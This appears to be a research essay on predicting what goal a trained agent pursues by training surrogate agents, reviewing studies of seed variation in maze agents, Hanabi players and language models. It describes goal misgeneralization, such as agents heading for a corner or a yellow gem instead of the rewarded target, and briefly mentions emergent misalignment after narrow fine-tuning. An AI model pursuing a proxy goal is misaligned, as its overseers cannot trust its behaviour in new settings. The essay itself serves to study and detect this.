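The researchers tested two practical versions, which both keep a store of 4,096 high-regret mazes for the agent to practice on. One only replays stored mazes, and the other, called ACCEL, also makes random edits to them. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based versions generalized correctly when 1% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. With exactly computed regrets, ACCEL was robust in all three of the paper's environments at every share of such mazes above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. With no such mazes, it worked only if its edits could create them.

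The results were worse when the program had to estimate regret from the highest score seen so far. In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom gets a high score by chance in the mazes that matter, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The regret-based runs also took roughly twice as long.

For the theorem to give reliable surrogates, the reward must be correct in the relevant mazes and the agent must be able to see everything that matters. Suppose the set includes two mazes that the mouse can't tell apart, like the two junctions described earlier, and a wrong turn loses the whole reward. Then no policy can bring its worst-case regret below 0.5, so the agent has no incentive to get its regret below 0.5 in any other maze, even one where the cheese is in plain view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term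 for this unavoidable regret to their bound for partly hidden environments.

The theorem also bounds lost reward, not behavior. In the earlier example, going to the corner before the cheese reduced the reward by 0.033, so with ε at 0.05, a mouse that always makes this detour in that maze is within the bound. A surrogate trained this way could therefore still give the wrong answer on a test of which place the mouse reaches first. Even a perfect surrogate of this kind shows what a competent pursuer of the reward does, whereas the target probably had ordinary training.

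### A guarantee that assumes optimal behavior

The investigator might try to do without surrogates. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can design the environments needs only a few experiments to recover an agent's reward. The method can reach any desired precision, except for some ambiguity that always remains. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes no decision, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal.

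The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One environment can contain many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The value of α at which its choice changes gives that state's reward, and each round halves the range of possible values for all states at once. With 16 states, 4 rounds find the best state, 4 find the worst, and 7 more determine all the other rewards to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

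Amin and Singh regard this much control as unrealistic, and they also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments. In their simulation, the observer could only place walls in a 10 by 10 grid in which one cell was worth 10 points and five were worth 1. Even with the best of the 100 single mazes they tried, the estimate for at least one cell was off by more than 5 points. Adding mazes one at a time, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, was effective. They prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy if it is allowed more experiments by a logarithmic factor.

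All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward in every environment, which is the strictest form of the pursuit hypothesis. If a misgeneralized mouse always chose the corner over the cheese, the method would assign the corner the higher reward. That would correctly describe what the mouse pursues, but possibly not the reward it was trained on.

A different problem arises if the agent isn't optimal for any reward except a constant one. Suppose it prefers cell A to B in one environment, B to C in another, and C to A in a third. The only rewards that fit all three choices give A, B and C the same value. Because a constant reward fits any behavior, the method can never rule out every reward, and an agent with inconsistent preferences will look indifferent instead. Trained networks could well have inconsistent preferences in the lottery environments, which look nothing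 like a maze.

### Limits on predicting behavior in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows what an agent pursues may still be unable to predict its choices in a new environment. They assume the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will turn out best. They also assume the model is correct about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. The observer knows the reward and sees the decisions and their results, but not the model.

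Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40% of patients have level 1. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then has to treat patients who also take a drug that puts everyone at level 1. The observed data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level, so treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Treatment 1 could therefore be better by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on all the observed data, but one favors treatment 1 and the other favors treatment 0.

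The observer can rule a decision out only if its best case is worse than some other decision's worst case. With the same success rates at level 1, that would require more than two thirds of patients to have been at that level already. The paper gives the exact condition for changes that fix a variable at a known value. Data from several environments narrow the range. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

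Two mouse agents could both pursue the cheese and still act differently in a maze with a new kind of floor, because one treats the floor as passable and the other as a wall. These bounds cover every model that fits the data, including ones that training would hardly ever produce. Surrogates can help by showing which models a given kind of training tends to produce.

The results so far assume that the agent's goal is the reward the observer sees. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted a substitute for that reward. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the observer can predict nothing about what the agent will do in the new environment. If the agent counts an outcome as good at least 90% of the time when it is good under the reward, the range in the medical example is from 64 points worse to 82 points better. So knowing that the target learned from the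 cheese reward doesn't by itself limit what it will do in a new maze. The observer also needs some link between the training reward and the pursued goal, such as the estimate of 8 out of 10 in the running example.

### Whether only the pursued goal matters

One can object that the training hypothesis doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to use an agent, who wants to know what the agent will pursue. The CoinRun researchers knew exactly which reward they had used, but this didn't tell them that the agent would run past the coin. A developer who knows the reward is certain of the training hypothesis from the start and would learn nothing by testing it.

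The objection seems right about what the investigator ultimately wants to know, but it doesn't justify ignoring how the agent was trained, because the training reward affects the probabilities before the test. Suppose an agent pursuing either goal goes to that goal's location in 90% of runs, and the target walks to the corner in its one test run. If the investigator started at 50% for "pursues cheese", the probability falls to 10%. If the investigator knows that the target learned from the cheese reward, and that 8 in 10 surrogates trained on it pursue cheese, the probability starts at 80% and falls only to 31%. Another run would then be well worthwhile.

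A pursuit hypothesis can also be only partly true of an agent, whereas the question of which reward it learned from has a definite answer. The agents with blind spots reached the cheese from some positions but not others, so "pursues cheese" is partly true of them, and "pursues the corner" may be too. An investigator who expects such agents can add a mixed goal to the candidates, such as "the cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner", and also train surrogates on it.

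## How differently agents trained on the same reward behave in new environments

Only a few experiments have trained enough agents on the same reward, with little changed besides the seed, to measure a split like the eight-to-two one invented for the running example. These experiments used small mazes and cooperative games. In the most thorough one, nearly all of the hundred agents behaved the same way on one test, but the same agents were divided on another.

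### The yellow gem, tested on hundreds of agents

Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a yellow line prefers a yellow gem to a red line. They based this finding on 102 runs, leaving out those in which the agent had to cross the red line to get to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When the line is erased, the agent isn't choosing between color and shape. The line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

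They therefore built a simpler maze. It is always 5 by 5 and has no dead ends, so the agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. The objects have pure colors, and touching either one ends the run. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In most conditions they trained 100 agents with identical code and reward but different seeds, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. Every agent then ran through the same 1,000 new mazes.

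The researchers measured capability by the average length of a run, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. They measured preference by the share of runs in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent that pursues only one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. When the researchers made the second object invisible, an agent heading for the yellow line still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference for an object and 20% as a full preference for the other.

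Randomness in an agent's behavior reduces how much a single run can reveal. If two agents with different goals choose a given option with probabilities p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the expected information gain from one run is only 0.28 bits. Over 1,000 runs, however, chance typically shifts an agent's measured preference by less than 2 percentage points, so a gap between 80% and 20% reflects a difference between the agents.

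The table gives the results most relevant to choosing tests. Each row describes 100 agents, and the first two rows describe the same 100.

| Trained to reach | Background | Choice in the test | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Near-agreement: most strongly prefer the gem, several have no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Split: many prefer the line, others the gem |
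| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many showing no strong preference |
| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

Langosco and colleagues reported that their result was consistent across several seeds, and the first row supports this for the test they used. But that consistency did not show that agents would differ on the green line. An investigator with a single surrogate would have correctly predicted what most of the other agents did on the red line and the gem, but could not have reliably predicted the next agent on the green line and the gem.

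### Why the seeds disagreed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how a picture reaches the network, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so on a black background the yellow line looks exactly the same in the red and green grids. A network can solve every training maze using either grid, and the reward doesn't favor one over the other.

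Which color grid an agent relies on matters only in the tests. An agent that relies on the green grid can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line, so it also goes to the gem when the other option is a green line. If an agent that relies on the green grid has to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, both are equally bright in that grid, and it presumably goes to the line because the shape is familiar.

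If this account is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one probably rely on green, so they should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. Among the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, those that chose the green line more often did tend to choose the gem more often, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

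The backgrounds probably explain why the agents agreed on the red line in the first row. The game's textures are not spread evenly over the three colors, which can make an object easier to find in one grid than in another. When the researchers trained new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the red line and the green line against the gem were much more similar. How much the agents agreed on a test therefore seems to have depended on the backgrounds, which have nothing to do with the reward.

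On a black background, a red line appears in only one grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization from agents trained on it. Instead, about half of the agents went to the yellow line and half to the red gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

An investigator who listed only "yellow things" and "lines" as candidate goals would have missed the difference that apparently divided many of these agents. An agent that picks the green line over the yellow gem seems to pursue lines, but it may completely ignore a red line, which a test with only one color of line can't reveal.

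It is uncertain how far these results carry over to larger agents. Pure colors made two of the grids interchangeable, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that real images rarely have such colors and that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. An agent with richer input might have fewer equivalent ways of solving its task, or many more. But the experiment does show that agents can agree on one new test and disagree on the next.

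### Behaviors that appear in one agent out of 512

To look for rarer behavior, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so agents can solve the same mazes in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair.

Of the 512 agents trained on the same reward, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue, although it readily went for purple lines. Two agents had no preference between a yellow line and the white line they had trained on, seemingly because they ignored the blue channel, the only one in which the two colors differ.

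The researchers looked for unusual agents by applying clustering and outlier detection to 22 measurements per agent, and a search that wide will turn up some agent that looks strange. For example, one agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Its preferences were so close to even that the researchers attributed this cycle to chance. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the white-gem agent, which showed a strong preference over 1,000 runs.

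One case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of how rare such an agent is. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, a set of ten surrogates has only a 2% chance of including one. An investigator who trains ten surrogates will therefore usually not see this behavior, and may give it a probability of zero. If the target agent then behaved this way, the investigator would rule out the reward it was trained on.

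Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that large AI models could have similar outliers, but they consider it infeasible to repeat the experiment on the most advanced ones.

### Agents with different training histories

Two agents trained on the same reward can still differ because of what each learned earlier. Brown and Young studied this by varying the sequence of training stages, which they call a pipeline. In their 8 by 8 grid mazes, the goal is an object with one of three colors and one of four shapes. The agent earns 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 for every other step.

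Twelve agents were trained first, one for each combination of color and shape. Copies of each agent were then trained on eight red or black goals, one copy per goal, which produced 96 agents trained in two stages. Another 190 agents came from pipelines in which some mazes also contained a distractor object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

Each test places two objects in a new maze. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including shapes that no agent had trained on. These objects make 276 pairs, and each agent did 100 runs with each pair.

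The training reward does not require an agent to have consistent preferences among objects it has never had to choose between. To check whether the agents did, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent with the Elo system used to rate chess players. The difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other. If an agent chooses A over B in 73% of runs and B over C in 73%, it should choose A over C in 88%. They fitted the scores on three quarters of each agent's pairs and tested them on the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

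So a single agent's choices on some tests predict most of its choices on others. This helps when testing a target agent, but a second agent from the same pipeline might still rank the objects differently.

An agent trained on one object and then on another still went after objects that resembled the first, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red. The second goal's shape then influenced its choices much less than if it had trained on that goal alone. Swapping the order of the stages changed the agent's preferences considerably only when the goals shared a feature.

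Brown and Young's model of these effects gives each color and each shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. In the simplest version, training on a goal raises the values of its color and shape by equal amounts until they add up to some fixed total, say 1. An agent trained on a red diamond ends with 0.5 for red and 0.5 for diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds 0.25 each to red and cross. The agent ends with 0.75 for red, 0.25 for cross and still 0.5 for diamond.

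If the order is reversed, the agent ends with 0.5 for cross and 0.25 for diamond. Both agents trained on the same two rewards, but given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the first will tend to go to the diamond and the second to the cross.

The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Given only an agent's pipeline, it predicted the more frequent outcome in 87.71% of the tests that weren't near-ties, or 79.03% if runs in which the agent reached neither object are excluded. With those runs included, accuracy was 77.28% for a version that used only the last goal and 87.10% for one that used every goal but ignored their order. Knowing an agent's earlier goals therefore improves predictions a good deal, but knowing their order adds little on average.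 Surrogates trained only on the target's latest reward would lack the information about earlier goals.

Each pipeline produced only one agent, which makes the remaining errors hard to interpret. Brown and Young measure the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Guessing equal odds for every outcome gives 0.368. The model gives 0.151, and 0.153 on pipelines left out of the fitting. Fitting the values of colors and shapes directly to each agent's own choices gives 0.125.

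Predicting from the pipeline instead of from the agent raises the error from 0.125 to 0.151. Some of this increase may come from flaws in the model, which a better model could remove. The rest may come from the seed, and no model that uses only the pipeline could remove that part, because it must make the same prediction for every agent from that pipeline. The seed could account for none of the increase or all of it. It could also cause some of the 0.125 error, if it produces quirks that a sum of color and shape values can't describe. Training a second agent from each pipeline would have separated the two sources.

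Brown and Young's defense that many similar pipelines serve a similar purpose holds for averages. Many agents trained on crosses, so their individual differences should largely cancel out in the finding that cross was the most influential feature. But averaging doesn't measure how much agents with the same training differ from one another, which is what an investigator with one target agent needs to know. The results also come from a single network design and training algorithm, in mazes built so that every goal combines a color and a shape.

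### Partners who trained separately

The largest measured gaps between agents trained on the same reward come from cooperative games, in which each player must adapt its moves to its partner's. The usual training method is self-play, where the agent controls both players, so its partner always shares its habits.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, which are all equally good. If two agents from separate training runs then play together, they match only one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average, even though each is optimal with the partner it trained with.

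Other-Play solves this by training each agent with a partner for whom it randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game, such as the nine levers. The agents then can't rely on any one of the nine, so they choose the lever with a reward of 0.9.

They also tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, give each other hints, and together score up to 25 points. For each training method, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each. They then paired every agent with itself and with the other 11. In some versions, they also trained the network to predict whether each card was playable.

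| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about 24 when an agent plays with itself, so that score does not show the differences in the last column. The failures come from private conventions. One self-play agent hinted at the fifth color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

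The 12 agents differed in network design as well as seed, so the drop to 2.52 isn't due to the seed alone. Hu and colleagues also report on a self-play agent from earlier work that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. They had picked that agent for its score with others, so a typical agent would probably have done worse. With Other-Play, the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, and different strategies emerged as the networks grew more complex.

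These agents all learned from the game's score and were very good at earning it, and there is no sign that any pursued something else. They differ because several conventions work equally well and each training run settles on one. The choice matters a great deal in Hanabi because the partner has to know which convention is in use, whereas in the open grid the agent could take any of the equally good routes and still end at the cheese.

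So if an investigator tests an agent by pairing it with a surrogate, a bad result could mean that the agent isn't trying to score well, or only that its conventions differ from the surrogate's. For the same reason, scores with unfamiliar partners are a poor measure of how differently two agents would act when each is alone in a maze.

### Making the seeds agree

Some training methods remove much of the disagreement, but their agents score lower with copies of themselves. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares two methods in three-player Hanabi, using three training runs of each. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 in groups that mixed agents from different runs. The paper's own method, which at its first level trains agents to play without conventions, scored 20.52 with copies and 20.41 in mixed groups.

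Another approach is to increase the entropy bonus. For a single agent in a problem solved exactly, even a tiny bonus leaves only one best policy. With two learners, the best reply to a given partner is unique, but several pairs of policies can still be best replies to each other. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, when the bonus is above some threshold, an idealized form of training reaches the same pair of policies from every starting point. The proof covers policies written out as tables and training in the limit of infinitely small steps.

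One example is a game with three actions. Two players earn 2 points if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third, they earn 1. Agents trained with a small bonus settle on the first or second action, so two agents from different runs either earn 2 or lose 2, and the average over many pairs is 0. In experiments with five seeds at each setting, the agents became fully compatible once the bonus weight passed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

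Forkel and colleagues found that in Hanabi, ordinary training with a bonus for randomness, weighted at 0.05, made agents from different seeds cooperate almost perfectly. In Yokai, a newer game, a bonus large enough to make all the seeds agree produced extremely poor play, even when the trained agents always took their most probable action, which removes that randomness.

An investigator could use a large bonus to make surrogates agree, but that wouldn't make them better predictors of the target. If the target trained with a small bonus, it could have learned any of several conventions, and surrogates trained with a large bonus wouldn't show that range.

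In the most recent experiment, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the seed captures as much variation as having someone else write the training code. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, they trained 176 agents to play Yokai with Other-Play, using eight seeds for each of 22 versions of the code. The versions differed in details such as the number of network layers, how the starting weights were drawn, and whether the learning rate fell during training. The researchers discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves.

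In the remaining 11, agents from the same version scored 4.89 on average when paired with each other, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.61 to 5.17 and 4.75 to 4.94, overlap, so in this setting changing the code added no measurable disagreement beyond what the seeds produced. The researchers tested only one game and one training algorithm. That algorithm, Other-Play, is designed to prevent many of the conventions on which agents might otherwise differ, so ordinary self-play could produce a different result.

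Wolski and colleagues also observed that the scores of separately trained pairs tended to cluster around several distinct values. In one version of the code, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents than the other five. Someone who trained only two or three agents with that code could easily have seen only strong ones, or mostly weak ones.

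## Which sources of variation the surrogates should cover, and how many are needed

Surrogates predict the target agent well only if the target could have been another draw from the population they were sampled from. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the method of drawing initial weights, and the loss (the error score that training reduces). Most published results about models like BERT, an early Google language model, came from a few downloaded copies. Those results described the copies but not what the procedure tends to produce, so the team trained 25 more BERT models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) formalizes this idea as a probability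 distribution over trained models, determined by the architecture and training process.

The investigator should train each surrogate with the target's own procedure, using the candidate goal as the reward. They should hold fixed whatever they know about the target's training and can reproduce, and vary the rest, including the seed, which is usually unknown.

Suppose the mouse's network first learned to play thousands of other games, and its developer published that network before training it on the cheese maze. The surrogates should all start from the published network, because starting some of them from other networks would add differences that the target can't have. If the developer published only a description of the first stage, the investigator has to repeat that stage several times. Surrogates that all started from a single repeat would be too alike to show how the target may well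 differ from them.

### Changing nothing but the seed

One surrogate per goal would be enough if every run of the procedure went wrong in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls failures of this kind structural. One of its examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around spots they judged to be cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any network that did as well as possible on those images would use them. When a problem is underspecified, the training data doesn't determine which cue a network uses, so identically trained networks can fail in different ways.

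*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They scored practically the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of corrupted photographs, such as pixelated or blurred ones. A classifier that did well on one kind of corruption did not necessarily do well on another. The paper reports a similar pattern in classifiers that look for eye disease in retinal images, when they were tested on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

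A seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues changed only the initial weights to train ten copies of an image classifier, all with accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each copy, they measured how differently its internal layers responded to every pair of 1,000 test images. In the last layers, two copies shared on average 44% of the variation in these differences, about as little as networks that had learned the same categories from entirely separate images. Copies of a second architecture shared 71%, so the size of the spread depends on the network's design.

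These measurements describe what happens inside the network, and two networks can process images differently and still give the same answers. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents are more direct evidence that changing the seed can change what an agent goes after.

### Reseeding only the last stage

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents (pretraining), then trains for much less time on a particular task or style of answer (fine-tuning). Sellam and colleagues estimate that each BERT pretraining run took 1,728 hours of computing on Google's specialized chips, so an investigator will be tempted to pretrain once, or to download a pretrained model, and to change the seed only in fine-tuning.

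Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured what this shortcut can miss. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and pretrained 278 small language models, differing only in seed, on statements about the distances, angles and other geometric relations between the cities. The models never saw the coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In fine-tuning, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. The test mixed the two groups.

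The final pretraining losses of the 278 models were within 5% of one another, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07, just above the 0.06 expected from random guessing, to 0.50. Of these models, 216 scored 0.205 or lower, which is possible without understanding how the two groups of cities relate. Only 15 reached 0.30. The models that failed the test did about as well on the fine-tuning task as those that passed.

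Yang and Park then took 43 of the pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in test accuracy. (It accounted for 89.9% in a smaller experiment, but they had picked those models to cover the whole range from bad to good, which raises the share.) An investigator who reseeds only the fine-tuning therefore sees the remaining 26.4% of the variance, and gets a standard deviation about half as large as it should be, since √0.264 is 0.51.

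How much information is lost depends on the pretrained model. Over 14 fine-tuning seeds, one of the best pretrained models scored between 0.34 and 0.45, one in the middle between 0.09 and 0.31, and one of the worst between 0.05 and 0.10. An investigator who happened to pretrain one of the worst models would see all 14 surrogates fail and could easily conclude that the procedure always produces failures.

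But the fine-tuning seed sometimes matters more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small component that gives the answer. On new sentences of the usual kind, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. A second test included sentences that required them to recognize, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, though they performed fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories.

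The copies also seem to fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 networks, in which one group used grammar with some success and the other only checked which words the two sentences shared. The two groups lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

D'Amour and Heller likewise report wide variation on corrupted photographs after changing only the fine-tuning seed of a very large image model. So a wide spread among surrogates that share a pretrained model is real, and the investigator should use it. A narrow spread shows little about the spread across pretraining runs, because the shared model may be why the surrogates agree. This isn't a problem when the target descends from the same model.

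It is unclear how far the 73.6% applies to ordinary language models, because Yang and Park's world is artificial and their models are tiny. They also fine-tuned ten public versions each of two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, on facts about invented people. Across the ten versions, accuracy on questions that combine two facts ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. They used one fine-tuning seed per version, so some of this range may come from the fine-tuning seed.

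Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained those versions for *PolyPythias*, using ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly stable across seeds, and only two of the 50 models stood out, both of the largest size. Agreement on individual questions was lower, at about 0.5 between models with different seeds, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Models with similar overall scores can therefore make many different choices, and a test maze usually measures a single choice.

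### Preferences and biases after fine-tuning

Studies of what language models prefer, rather than how accurate they are, seldom use more than three seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) covers 32 biases known from human psychology, such as favoring a treatment with "90% survival" over one with "10% mortality". The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models with three seeds each, and swapped the fine-tuning data between the models. Some biases barely changed with the seed, while others were near zero for one seed and much stronger for another. Overall, bias scores varied only slightly more across seeds than scores on a test of knowledge.

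The models' patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. However, the two pretrained models differed in architecture and pretraining data, so this result shows that the starting model matters but doesn't isolate the effect of its seed.

Itzhak and colleagues also compared the average bias scores of their three fine-tuned copies with the scores of the model that the original developers had fine-tuned, much as an investigator would compare surrogates with a target. The correlation was 0.49 for one pretrained model and 0.59 for the other, so the copies accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in the original's biases. Part of the gap is due to the copies' less compute-intensive fine-tuning method and, for one of the models, a much smaller sample of the data. Even so, the result suggests that surrogates from an approximate copy of the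 target's training predict its general tendencies better than its behavior on any single test.

The training method used in the last stage also affects the spread. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers five sequences of fine-tuning stages on three pretrained models, and reruns every stage for each of three seeds. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, generally made the learned preferences less sensitive to the seed than training on example answers did. A reinforcement learning method may have made them more sensitive, since the model learns from answers that it samples itself. Surrogates that replace the target's reinforcement learning with a method that needs less compute could therefore be too similar to each other.

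Many results in this area come from one run per condition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task leads to harmful behavior in unrelated situations. It compares eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. As stated in the paper, its error estimates therefore reflect the choice of test questions and not the variation between fine-tuning runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a final training stage with three seeds, which gave accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672. All three runs started from the same earlier stages, so they don't measure the variation of the whole process, a limitation the paper reports.

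### Architecture, settings and length of training

An investigator who doesn't know the target's architecture or training settings has to decide whether to vary them as well. The evidence is mixed. Wolski and colleagues found that in the card game Yokai, agents from different versions of the training code disagreed no more than agents that differed only in seed. D'Amour and colleagues conclude more generally that choices made for convenience, such as the learning rate schedule, can affect behavior in new situations without changing the ordinary test score. Brown and Young's agents also went after different objects depending on which goals they had trained on earlier, and sometimes on the order of those goals.

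These choices can also change how much the seeds disagree. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Much of the smaller model's variation came from the limited number of test questions. On an unlimited test, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08 points, a tenfold difference. Surrogates that use a smaller network than the target could therefore make the spread look much too small.

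Size can also have the opposite effect. Fehlauer and colleagues compared language models of five sizes, with five seeds each, and measured how much their next-word predictions differed. Early in training, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged as each began to use context in its own way, even though all their predictions were still improving. After that they slowly became more alike again, faster in the larger models. The smallest models ended up about as far apart as they had started.

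Surrogates that have smaller networks than the target, or whose training stops early to save time, may differ from one another more or less than agents trained like the target would. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models they studied disagreed most on rare words, and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. If this holds for agents, surrogates will disagree more in unusual mazes than their behavior in ordinary ones suggests.

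Where feasible, surrogates should have the target's architecture, size, training method and length of training, with a new seed for every training stage they don't share with the target. A new seed should change both the initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park recombined the initial weights of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the others. A run's original score didn't predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights, so a good result came from the combination of the two.

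### How many surrogates to train

Suppose an investigator trains ten surrogates on the cheese reward and all of them go to the displaced cheese. If the true share of cheese-trained agents that do something else is r, the chance of seeing none in n surrogates is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r for which this chance is still at least 5% is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 26% of agents with the same training behaved differently from the rest, a sample of ten surrogates would still include none of them about once in twenty tries.

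| Surrogates, none of which deviate | Highest deviation rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

For more than about 30 surrogates, the limit is close to 3 divided by n. Pushing it below 5% takes 59 surrogates, and pushing it below 1% takes 299. In the cheese maze, where a training run takes about 40 minutes, training that many would take 39 and 199 hours on one graphics processor. A small sample can easily miss a minority of models. Of Yang and Park's pretrained models, 15 (5.4%) reached a test accuracy of 0.30, so ten models picked at random would include none of them 57% of the time.

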